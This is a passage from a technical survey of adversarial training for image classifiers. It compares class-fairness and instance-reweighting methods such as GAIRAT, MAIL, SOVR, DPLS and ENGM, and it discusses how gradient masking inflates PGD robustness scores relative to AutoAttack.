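FRL and DAFA still improve worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack. ABSLD does better still, but its high average comes from distillation, which the other fairness methods in the table lack. Compared with distillation without class adjustments, which is the fair baseline, ABSLD loses 1.0 point of average accuracy and gains 5.5 points in the worst class. Class weights then add only 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 test images per class. Changing the radii as well adds another 3.2 points.

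The temperatures also help without a teacher. When Zhao and colleagues smoothed the ordinary labels by a different amount for each class, the worst class reached 25.7%, compared with 18.0% for uniform smoothing. The average fell by 1.1 points.

### Classes of different sizes

Real datasets are often long-tailed, with many images of a few classes and few of the rest. In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) kept 5,000 images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes and only 50 in each of the others. Average clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones after ordinary training, and 16 times as high after adversarial training, when three rare classes had 0% accuracy.

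The usual remedy is to give rare classes more weight. In a test with 5,000 cats and 50 horses, giving horses a weight of 150 raised robust accuracy on them from 0% to about 50%, but lowered it on cats from 100% to about 50%. In ordinary training, similar weighting barely affected the common class.

Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between the classes. For two classes with centres at −η and +η and equal variance σ², the best threshold in one dimension is

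$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}\log\frac{\rho}{K}$$

where the positive class is K times as common and the rare class has weight ρ. The closer the centres, the further a given weight moves the threshold. Take σ = 1 and K = 100. With centres at ±2, setting ρ to 100 raises accuracy on the rare class from 80% to 98% and costs the common class 2 points. If an attacker can move every point by 1, the same weight raises robust accuracy on the rare class from 10% to 84%, but costs the common class 16 points.

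Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, change the radius instead of the loss weight. Their method, RobustLT, gives class y the radius

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}$$

Here P(y′) is the share of training images in class y′, and K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y. If 90% of images belong to one class and 10% to another, α = 0.1 gives the classes radii of 0.9ε and 1.9ε respectively, and the average over images is still ε. Early in training, RobustLT also increases every radius gradually from zero.

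RobustLT raised standard training's AutoAttack accuracy from 26.15% to 27.49% on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 50 times the size of its smallest. It raised the accuracy of a stronger method, which already corrected the loss for class size, from 34.57% to 37.49%. The gain was only 0.09 points with adversarial weight perturbation. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, RobustLT raised standard training's PGD accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.28% to 16.32%.

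These averages count all classes equally, even though some classes have fewer training examples. Helping rare classes can therefore raise the average, whereas on balanced data, helping particular classes usually lowers it.

### What the average loses

In Lee and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs under a strong attack, DAFA raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.3% to 30.5%, while average accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.1%. If the same class remained the worst, the other nine lost an average of about 1.9 points. Other methods lower the average more. For example, worst-class adversarial training, a 2023 method that Zhao and colleagues also tested, gained 3.6 points over TRADES in the worst class but lost 2.2 on average.

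Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, apply worst-case weights to classes instead of images, and say that two epochs of fine-tuning can make a robust network fairer without lowering its overall accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports gains for both easy and hard classes from regularising hard examples. But *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that adjusting class weights lowered overall accuracy or robustness, and Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off remains.

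Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the attacker can choose the class. If attacks fall on all classes equally and every error is equally serious, average robust accuracy is the right measure, and class weights usually lower it. An attacker who can choose will target the weakest class. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that is reliable overall but vulnerable on a few signs. For such a system the worst class matters more, and losing one or two points of average robust accuracy may be acceptable. Even with ABSLD's best version, however, an attack on the weakest class succeeds 65% of the time.

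## How boundary-weighted models fare under stronger attacks

GAIRAT and MAIL both beat standard adversarial training against PGD on CIFAR-10, but do worse than it under stronger attacks. These attacks use the same perturbation radius, so the additional adversarial examples they find were in the region PGD could search, but PGD missed them.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Dorjan Hitaj and colleagues exposed the problem by multiplying the network's logits by a constant α before softmax and leaving the rest of PGD unchanged. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 on wide ResNets trained only on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.031.

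| Training method | PGD-20, α = 1 | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD-40, five starts, α = 1 | PGD-40, five starts, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling the logits made PGD weaker against the two unweighted methods and much stronger against GAIRAT. An attacker can choose the best α for each network, so a fair comparison uses each method's lowest accuracy. Against PGD-20, GAIRAT leads standard training by 7.0 points without scaling, but trails it by 2.8 points on this comparison. The comparison is slightly rough because the figures for α = 1 come from GAIRAT's own paper, while Hitaj and colleagues trained a new GAIRAT network for α = 10.

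Even 200 small PGD steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so running PGD for longer, a common check on an attack, gives false reassurance here.

The attack scales the logits by α only while it searches for a perturbation. The network then classifies the perturbed image with its unscaled logits, though scaling them would not change the prediction.

### Why the scale matters

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

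$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

PGD pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability, although the model misclassifies the image if just one of them overtakes the true class.

Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 0.5, one rival 0.4 and the other eight classes 0. Softmax is then almost flat, with probabilities of 0.15 for the true class, 0.13 for the rival and 0.09 for each of the others. The rival has only 16% of the total probability of the wrong classes, so PGD pushes mostly towards classes much further from overtaking the true one. Multiplying the logits by α = 10 gives 5, 4 and 0, and raises the rival's share to 87%. PGD then pushes mainly towards the rival, as an attack on the logit margin would.

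Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent robustness to weak gradients, which scaling strengthens. But weak gradients alone should not stop PGD, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The direction of the gradient probably matters more than its strength, unless the entries are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

Scaling has the opposite effect on a confident network. It can make the true class's probability round to 1, which leaves PGD with a gradient of zero, as in the defence that Croce and Hein tested. In failures of this kind, called gradient masking, the network looks robust only because the attack gets no useful gradient from it.

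Confident networks can mask gradients without deliberate scaling. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on voting data that often gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1. Some of their gradients were zero, and a modified DLR loss fixed this.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* deliberately produced the effect in a language model that classifies film reviews. Scaling up the logits raised the model's accuracy against one word-substitution attack from 17.8% to 54.4%, while its accuracy on clean text stayed at 89.0%. DDi, the training method that Latorre's group proposed, made text models similarly overconfident, and most of their apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker rescaled the logits. The paper recommends trying different scales in every robustness test of a language model, and GAIRAT's results are a good reason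 to do the same for image models.

### The main comparison under AutoAttack

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, compared most of the well-known weighted methods under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. They trained each network three times. Most methods used ten-step PGD at the same radius, while MMA set its own radius for each image. They used early stopping, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against PGD on the test images. The average AutoAttack accuracies were:

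| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| Entropy weighting | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |

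GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA are about 4 to 11 points below standard training in every column. The ranking of the other methods depends on the dataset. MART is worse than standard training on CIFAR-10 but better on SVHN, and entropy weighting clearly helps only on SVHN. TRADES, which does not weight examples, beats standard training everywhere except on CIFAR-100.

MART also does relatively better when the test radius is larger than the training radius. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy at 12/255 was 29.6%, compared with 28.6% for standard training and about 19% for GAIRAT.

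Entropy weighting probably avoids GAIRAT's collapse because its weights are mild. Kanai and colleagues describe a full loss in which each image's weight is 1 plus a normalised entropy that averages 1 over the batch. An image therefore gets at least half the average weight, even if the network is completely certain about it.

Results for individual attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s show how the methods fail:

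| Method | PGD, 100 steps | PGD on CW loss, 100 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| MART | 54.0% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| MMA | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| Entropy weighting | 52.3% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 48.2% |

SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at random nearby points, so it should be weaker than PGD, which computes the gradient directly, and against the standard network it is. But against GAIRAT, SPSA lowers accuracy 14.6 points further than PGD does, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. MAIL shows the same pattern to a lesser extent.

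MMA fails differently. Its accuracy stays above 51% under PGD, the CW attack and SPSA, but falls to 37.2% under the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. If MMA had been tested only with the three simpler attacks, it would have seemed about as robust as standard training.

### Small logit margins

Kanai and colleagues trace the weakness to small logit margins. They computed the margin of every perturbed training image in CIFAR-10 and plotted a histogram for each method. Standard training produced two peaks, one near zero for the hard images and another at larger margins for the easy ones. GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA each produced a single sharp peak near zero. The extra weight did not enlarge the hard images' margins, and the easy images' margins shrank.

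By the end of training, the average margin was 3.66 for standard training, 0.26 for GAIRAT, 0.03 for MAIL and −0.56 for MMA. On SVHN, however, the two peaks seen with standard training at epoch 100 had merged into one by epoch 200.

Cross-entropy already produces only small gradients on easy images, and a tiny weight removes most of what is left. Training then does little to keep their margins large, so a stronger attack can cause errors on images that unweighted adversarial training would have protected.

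How large a margin needs to be depends on how quickly the logits change. Let Lₖ be the Lipschitz constant of logit k, the most it can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance between two images. An attack within radius ε can lower the true class's logit by at most L_y ε and raise another by at most Lₖ ε. The prediction is therefore certain to stay correct if

$$z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x) \;\ge\; \big(L_y + \max_k L_k\big)\,\varepsilon$$

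Suppose pixels are scaled from 0 to 1 and every logit has a Lipschitz constant of 20. A perturbation of radius 8/255 can then reduce the margin by at most about 1.25 (2 × 20 × 8/255), so an image with a margin of 1.5 is safe. An image with a margin of 0.3 has no such guarantee, but it may still be robust, because a single perturbation may not produce the largest possible change in both logits.

Margins mean little on their own, because scaling up the logits enlarges both sides of the inequality equally.

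Exact Lipschitz constants take too long to compute for deep networks, so Kanai and colleagues estimated them from the size of each logit's gradient at the image. This estimate can only be too low. By this measure, most weighted methods left more images without a guarantee than standard training did, and methods with more of these images tended to have lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

The same measurements help explain the high PGD scores. GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the image, but their logits had larger gradients, so a perturbation could change the logits considerably without raising the loss much. This fits the flat-softmax explanation, since the terms of the loss gradient that push the image towards many different classes partly cancel.

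The evidence is only correlational, and average margins don't reliably predict finer differences. On CIFAR-10, entropy weighting had a much smaller average margin than standard training (2.25 compared with 3.66) but almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The one-vs-the-rest loss

Instead of giving hard images a larger weight, Kanai and colleagues give them a different loss. The obvious choice would be to maximise the logit margin directly. They decided against it because the margin involves only the strongest wrong class, and an attack may raise another one further. It also lacks a standard guarantee that, with unlimited data, the classifier with the lowest loss makes the fewest errors. They chose the one-vs-the-rest loss (OVR), which has that guarantee:

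$$\ell_{\text{OVR}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-z_y}\big) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log\big(1 + e^{z_k}\big)$$

OVR treats each logit as a separate yes-or-no classifier. The true class's logit should be far above zero and every other logit far below zero, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between logits. OVR is never smaller than cross-entropy. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one, the OVR terms are 0.13, 1.31 and 0.69, which sum to 2.13, while cross-entropy is 0.41.

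Kanai and colleagues used a simplified problem with one image and K classes to compare how the two losses enlarge margins. Training changes the logits directly, without a network. The logits all start at zero and move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss, which has a constant weight w.

With cross-entropy, all the wrong classes keep equal logits by symmetry, and the margin m grows at the rate

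$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{Kw}{K - 1 + e^{m}}$$

Once m is large, the rate is roughly Kwe⁻ᵐ, so m is approximately log(Kwt) after time t. With OVR, the true class's logit z grows at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{w}{1 + e^{z}}$$

so z is approximately log(wt). The wrong logits fall at the same speed as the true one rises. The margin is therefore 2z, or about 2 log(wt).

After long training, the OVR margin is twice the cross-entropy margin, whatever the weights. Weighting cross-entropy by w adds only about log w to the margin, which becomes negligible relative to log t as the training time t grows. The effect of importance weights fades in ordinary training on separable data for the same reason.

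But the ratio approaches two very slowly. With ten classes and no extra weights, the equations give margins of 9.1 for OVR and 6.8 for cross-entropy at t = 100, a ratio of 1.3. At t = 10,000 the ratio is only 1.6. Multiplying the cross-entropy by 10 raises its margin at t = 100 to 9.2, slightly above OVR's. Over a training run of limited length, an ordinary weight on the cross-entropy could therefore increase this margin as much as OVR does.

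The simplified problem also leaves out much of what makes adversarial training difficult. In a real network, all images share the same parameters, so enlarging one image's margin can shrink another's, and the attack changes each image as training goes on. The proof also does not cover Lipschitz constants, so it cannot show that larger margins make a network more robust.

In adversarial training experiments with a ResNet-18, the average margin with OVR was 1.87 times that with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, 1.76 times on SVHN and 1.56 times on CIFAR-100. Networks trained with Kanai and colleagues' final method, which uses OVR only for hard images, had logit gradients about the same size as those from standard training, so their larger margins were not just the result of scaling up every logit.

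### Switching between two losses

The final method, switching one-vs-the-rest (SOVR), runs PGD as usual and then sorts the batch by logit margin. The M% of images with the smallest margins get the OVR loss, multiplied by a constant λ, and the rest get ordinary cross-entropy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, M is 40 and λ is 0.4, so about 51 images in a batch of 128 get OVR. Sorting adds almost no training time.

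| Data and network | Standard, AutoAttack | SOVR, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Combining SOVR with TRADES raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy to 49.8%. SOVR also raised accuracy by 1.0 point when added to adversarial weight perturbation and by 1.6 points when added to training with a million generated images. These small but consistent improvements suggest that concentrating on hard images can help if the method does not neglect the easy ones.

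Against 100-step PGD, SOVR scored 50.9%, 1.6 points below standard training. GAIRAT showed the reverse pattern, and a researcher who tested only with PGD would have ranked GAIRAT 11 points ahead.

Some of SOVR's advantage may come from tuning. Kanai and colleagues searched over many values of M and λ, settings that standard training does not have. But they report that SOVR matched or beat standard training at every value they tried.

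Margins do not fully explain SOVR's results either. Applying OVR to every image produced the largest margins on the training images, but the model was less robust than when OVR was applied to 40% of them, because the gap between training and test accuracy widened. On SVHN, SOVR was 2.9 points more robust than standard training, although their average margins were almost the same.

*ExGrad* (2026) also argues for measuring margins during training. An update can lower the loss while shrinking the margins of some adversarial examples, and training with fixed loss weights does not detect this. ExGrad tries each of several candidate updates, measures how the margins change, and restores the parameters. It then combines the candidates into a single update.

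### Replies from GAIRAT's and MAIL's authors

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that its method, GAIRAT, withstands some attacks less well than PGD. Its conclusion argues that nobody can expect training under one attack to protect against every other attack, and suggests training on several attacks at once. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also warns that adversarial training can overfit to the attack it uses.

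But standard adversarial training also uses only PGD. In Kanai and colleagues' tests, the model it produced was 4.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, while GAIRAT's was 24.3 points less accurate. AutoAttack also keeps its changes within the same limits as PGD, so it finds adversarial examples that adversarial training is supposed to prevent.

GAIRAT's paper also reports that the CW attack reduces the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard training to about 40%, and attributes this to the mismatch between CW and the PGD perturbations used in training. Later tests found accuracy that low only for GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues measured 40.0% for GAIRAT and 50.0% for standard training, and Wang and colleagues, who developed MAIL, measured 39.9% and 51.6%.

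Using a different training attack doesn't necessarily help either. When Wang and colleagues trained MAIL on CW perturbations instead of PGD ones, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.2% to 37.2%.

GAIRAT's paper includes one good AutoAttack result, 59.64% for a wide ResNet trained with 500,000 extra images. The same kind of training without GAIRAT's weights scored 59.53%, only 0.11 points lower. Unlike ordinary GAIRAT, this version divides the TRADES penalty between two perturbed copies of each image, giving a weight of w to the PGD copy and 1 − w to the CW copy. Every image therefore keeps the same total weight, so the result doesn't support reducing the influence of easy images.

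MAIL has a stronger defence. Its authors included AutoAttack in their original paper, and they recommend the combination with TRADES as the default:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.90% | 48.46% | 46.58% | 24.76% |
| GAIRAT | 33.35% | 40.30% | 37.00% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | 44.22% | 47.10% | 41.12% | 22.44% |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 53.40% | 45.74% | 24.90% |
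| MAIL with TRADES | 50.60% | 53.90% | 49.10% | 24.80% |

On its own, MAIL is worse than standard training in all four columns. Adding it to TRADES gains 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 3.4 on SVHN, but makes little difference in the other two columns. These gains are some of the best evidence that boundary weights can add real robustness.

The combination with TRADES probably works better because every image keeps a meaningful influence on training. The weights apply only to the penalty on changes in the output, so every image keeps its full cross-entropy loss on the clean version. The weights also vary much less, with the hardest image getting at most 7.4 times the weight of the easiest, compared with about three million times when MAIL is used alone.

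A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the sigmoid in the TRADES version with a hinge function, which gives zero weight to every image on one side of a cut-off. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.6% to 43.4%, well below TRADES without weights, while accuracy against PGD fell by only 1.4 points. The formula as printed removes the hard images, the opposite of MAIL's aim, so its sign may be a misprint, but the hinge removes images from the penalty with either sign.

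### Why the published figures differ

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.35% in tests by Wang and colleagues and 37.7% in tests by Kanai and colleagues. The discrepancy between sources matters more for MAIL, which scored 0.7 points below standard adversarial training in the paper that introduced it but 8.4 points below in Kanai and colleagues' tests.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because a weaker baseline makes MAIL's deficit look smaller. Standard training scored 44.9% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 48.0% in Kanai and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues used a starting learning rate one tenth as large and a penalty on large parameters seven times as strong.

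The two groups also used different settings for the weights. Kanai and colleagues set GAIRAT's offset λ to 3 instead of 0, which reduces the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from about 22,000 to 56. This may be why their GAIRAT networks did somewhat better than those of Wang and colleagues, even though the weights were active for 150 of the 200 epochs.

For MAIL, they set the cut-off β to 0.5 instead of the original −0.5. By the published formula, this should also make the weights milder, because more images fall on the high-weight side of the cut-off. The change therefore does not explain why MAIL did worse in their tests, unless the code uses the opposite sign convention.

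Kanai and colleagues' early stopping may have hurt both methods. A network that masks gradients looks best against PGD when the masking is strongest, so choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy could favor ones that are especially weak under AutoAttack. Choosing checkpoints with a stronger attack on held-out images would be fairer.

Despite these differences, GAIRAT scores at least eight points below standard adversarial training under AutoAttack in both groups' CIFAR-10 tests. MAIL without TRADES also consistently scores below standard adversarial training, but it is uncertain by how much.

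### Later tests

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found the same pattern. GAIRAT and MAIL improved on standard training against FGSM and PGD but did much worse against CW, AutoAttack and FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The paper's own weighted method, VIR-AT, beat MAIL by 5.0 points and GAIRAT by 9.6 under AutoAttack with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. It also improved on standard training against PGD without losing robustness to the stronger attacks.

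Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined gradient masking in other methods rather than retesting GAIRAT and MAIL. When *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) increased the number of attack steps from 10 to as many as 500, MART's accuracy dropped sharply. This suggests that even MART's milder weighting can cause a short attack to overestimate robustness, although MART also differs from standard training in other ways.

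*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a defence that masks parts of the input during training. The network was highly robust to standard gradient attacks, but its accuracy was close to zero under APGD with the DLR loss. Adding penalties that stabilise the logits restored much of its robustness to that attack but somewhat lowered its accuracy against PGD.

Unweighted methods can also have this problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites earlier work showing that TRADES masks gradients under some settings, so when a weighted method beats TRADES against PGD, the TRADES score may itself be inflated.

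Training with a better attack might prevent some of this masking. The adversarial training method that GPT-5.4 designed for Lyu and colleagues' benchmark uses such an attack, adding a logit-margin term to the cross-entropy that PGD maximises. This should make it harder for training to lower the loss by flattening the softmax output, because the margin term still directly drives the attack to push the strongest wrong class above the true one.

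## Reasons to give hard examples less weight

GAIRAT and MAIL fail under AutoAttack largely because they give easy images too little weight, so their failure does not show how much weight hard images should get. Some researchers argue that many hard images should get less than equal weight, because fitting them makes a network less robust on new images.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Ordinary training teaches the network to call that one picture a dog, but adversarial training teaches it to call every picture in the surrounding box a dog, which affects many more cat-like images. A correctly labelled but unusual image, such as a bird seen from behind through branches, can do similar harm if its identifying features appear in hardly any other pictures.

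Some images may also be impossible to learn robustly at a given radius. If two classes differ only in a pattern with a strength of +0.02 per pixel in one and −0.02 in the other, an attacker with a radius of 0.031 can reverse the pattern's sign. The network can then fit such an image only by memorising details specific to it.

Attacks also widen the gap in influence between hard and easy images. Suppose a linear two-class classifier gives the correct class a score of 1 on a hard image and 3 on an easy one. The cross-entropy gradients with respect to these scores have magnitudes of 0.27 and 0.05. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises the magnitudes to 0.50 and 0.12, so the gap grows from 0.22 to 0.38. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves that the gap always grows in this setting if the attack lowers the scores by less than their average.

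### Images that networks can only memorise

The same paper defines hard examples as the images that the network misclassifies most often over the course of training. The researchers then trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. They tested robustness with A³, a strong attack that adapts its starting points to the network.

| Training images | Clean | A³, radius 8/255 |
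|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Discarding the hardest fifth of the data made the network 1.6 points more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Discarding more than that began to reduce the benefit, which was also smaller at smaller perturbation radii.

The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in its training set, and 0% when they were not. Easy images showed no such contrast, since the network classified many of them correctly under attack without having trained on them. The 0% is partly expected, because the ranking selects images that networks get wrong.

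A test with random labels gives better evidence of memorisation. Replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones lowered robust accuracy at the end of training only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing those images instead raised it to 48.81%. The correct labels therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness, although they did help clean accuracy, which fell from 86.82% to 82.31% with random labels.

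Most of the hard images are probably not mislabelled. An ordinary network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean test accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. But with adversarial training on the hard set, clean accuracy fell to 45.47% at a radius of 2/255 and 19.92% at 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 8.68%, which is worse than guessing, while the easy set gave 39.56%. The hard images contain useful information about their classes, but the attack seems to destroy most of it.

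### A simplified model of the harm

The paper also proves that hard examples are harmful in a model with two equally common classes. Normal images have one strong feature, whose average value is μ for one class and −μ for the other, and many weak features with averages of ±ν. The attacker can shift a feature by ε, where ν < ε < μ, so only the strong feature is robust. Instead of the strong feature, hard images have a memorable one, which is as informative as the strong feature during training but only as informative as a weak one on new images.

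Adversarial training gives the weak features coefficients of zero. With m normal images and n hard ones, it gives the strong and memorable features coefficients in the ratio m to n. The robust accuracy on new normal images is then

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\mu-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\mu-\varepsilon-g)\big], \qquad g = \frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and b is a constant that the classifier adds to its score. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy. As n grows, g moves further from zero and both accuracies fall. On new hard images, clean accuracy rises with n and robust accuracy falls. Total clean accuracy usually rises too as long as hard images are a small enough minority, which fits the pruning results.

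The theorem requires a nonzero b, which the proof assumes without proving it. With b = 0, accuracy on normal images does not depend on n. Since the two classes are mirror images of each other, nothing in training favors any other value. The predicted harm is also small. With μ = 2, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, robust accuracy on normal images is 81.2% without hard images and 81.1% when they make up a fifth of the data. The model also assumes that hard images contain no robust feature, which is the main point in dispute. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem.

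### Softer labels for harder images

Instead of removing hard images, the paper makes their labels less certain. Its method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), counts each image's errors until epoch 90 and rescales the counts to a difficulty s between 0 and 1. The true class then gets a target probability of

$$t = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s$$

and the other classes share the rest. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5, so the hardest image has a target of 0.5 for its true class and about 0.06 for each of the other nine.

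DPLS changes the labels instead of the loss weights. The gradient that raises the true class's logit then has size t − p_y instead of 1 − p_y. For the hardest image, t is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.4 instead of 0.9 when p_y is 0.1, and zero when p_y reaches 0.5. A small loss weight would shrink the gradient but not bring it to zero at that point, so the network could still memorise the image eventually.

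| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean | A³ | A³, with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.19% | 51.80% | 54.08% |
| Removing the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% | 54.64% |
| Same smoothing for every image | 86.96% | 51.99% | 54.02% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 55.19% |

Uniform smoothing of about the same average strength barely helped, so the gain depends on smoothing hard images more. DPLS also raised accuracy against A³ by 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.8 on SVHN. On SVHN, however, accuracy against PGD rose by 23.7 points, a sign of gradient masking.

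Dong and colleagues had earlier blamed robust overfitting on memorised labels. As they corrupted more of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy widened steadily until training failed to converge. They argue that even a correct label can be too confident for a perturbed image. If the original image is close to the decision boundary, the perturbed version may be ambiguous, yet the usual label still assigns full probability to one class. Their method penalises overconfident predictions, using a running average of the network's earlier outputs. In the DPLS paper's comparison, this method raised A³ accuracy from 51.8% to 52.84%, while DPLS reached 53.98%.

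### Accuracy and robustness from different images

Hard images may help clean accuracy even if they do little for robustness. Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), sort images by "robustness confidence", a running average of the true class's probability under attack. They call images with low values accuracy-crucial and those with high values robustness-crucial.

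To test these names, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. After epoch 50, they changed the weight of either the clean term or the stability penalty in the TRADES loss, for either the 30% of images with the lowest confidence or the 30% with the highest.

Increasing the weight of the clean term from 1 to 1.5 on low-confidence images improved clean test accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. The same change on high-confidence images had little effect, probably because the network had already learned them. Weakening the stability penalty gained more clean accuracy per point of robustness lost on low-confidence images than on high-confidence ones, while strengthening it worked better on high-confidence images. The changes differed in size, with the penalty's weight ranging from 4 to 8 on low-confidence images and from 1 to 18 on high-confidence ones, but the trade-offs between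 clean accuracy and robustness still support treating the two groups differently.

Ge and colleagues therefore give each image its own penalty weight, which rises linearly with the image's confidence rank. If the weights run from 1 to 15, the lowest-confidence image gets 1, the middle one 8 and the highest 15. MART, by contrast, strengthens the same penalty on images to which the network gives a low clean probability.

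On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the new weights gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy against PGD-20. They also reduced robust overfitting, and a higher maximum weight reduced it further. PGD-20 is too weak a test to show that a weighted method adds robustness. The paper includes AutoAttack results for one-step training, where the method raised GradAlign's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.41% to 40.58%, but that version varied the size of the attack step instead of the loss weight.

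### Limiting each example's gradient

A trainer can also reduce the influence of extreme examples without deciding in advance which images are hard. Dabouei and colleagues' optimiser, ENGM, limits the length of each example's gradient to a maximum α. This is equivalent to giving the example a weight of

$$w_i = \min\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\|\nabla_\theta L_i\|},\, 1\Big)$$

With the paper's α of 5, examples with gradient lengths of 2, 5 and 20 get weights of 1, 1 and 0.25. The third example's weighted gradient then has length 5, the same as the second's.

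The case for a limit is stronger in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Dabouei and colleagues measured an average gradient length of 4.25 without perturbations, 10.04 at a radius of 8/255 and 14.21 at 10/255. After the learning rate fell, gradients shrank in ordinary training but grew in adversarial training. A theorem by Dong and colleagues gives one possible reason. When the parameters change, the gradient of the adversarial loss can change by up to 2εK more than that of the clean loss, where ε is the radius and K measures how sensitive the gradient is to changes in the image. Training can therefore be less stable at a larger radius.

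The optimisers gave these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Limit on the gradient | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.70% | 50.87% | 44.15% | 46.77% |
| On the whole batch | 83.98% | 51.88% | 46.62% | 47.59% |
| On each example (ENGM) | 83.44% | 53.04% | 52.76% | 49.24% |
| Same length for every example | 82.91% | 50.05% | 44.04% | 46.54% |

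ENGM gains 2.5 points under AutoAttack, compared with 2.2 points against PGD-20 at the best checkpoint, so there is no sign here of GAIRAT's problem. It almost eliminated robust overfitting and added 2.2 points under AutoAttack to both TRADES and MART. Giving every gradient the same length did not help, which suggests that the benefit comes from limiting the largest gradients while preserving the other differences in length.

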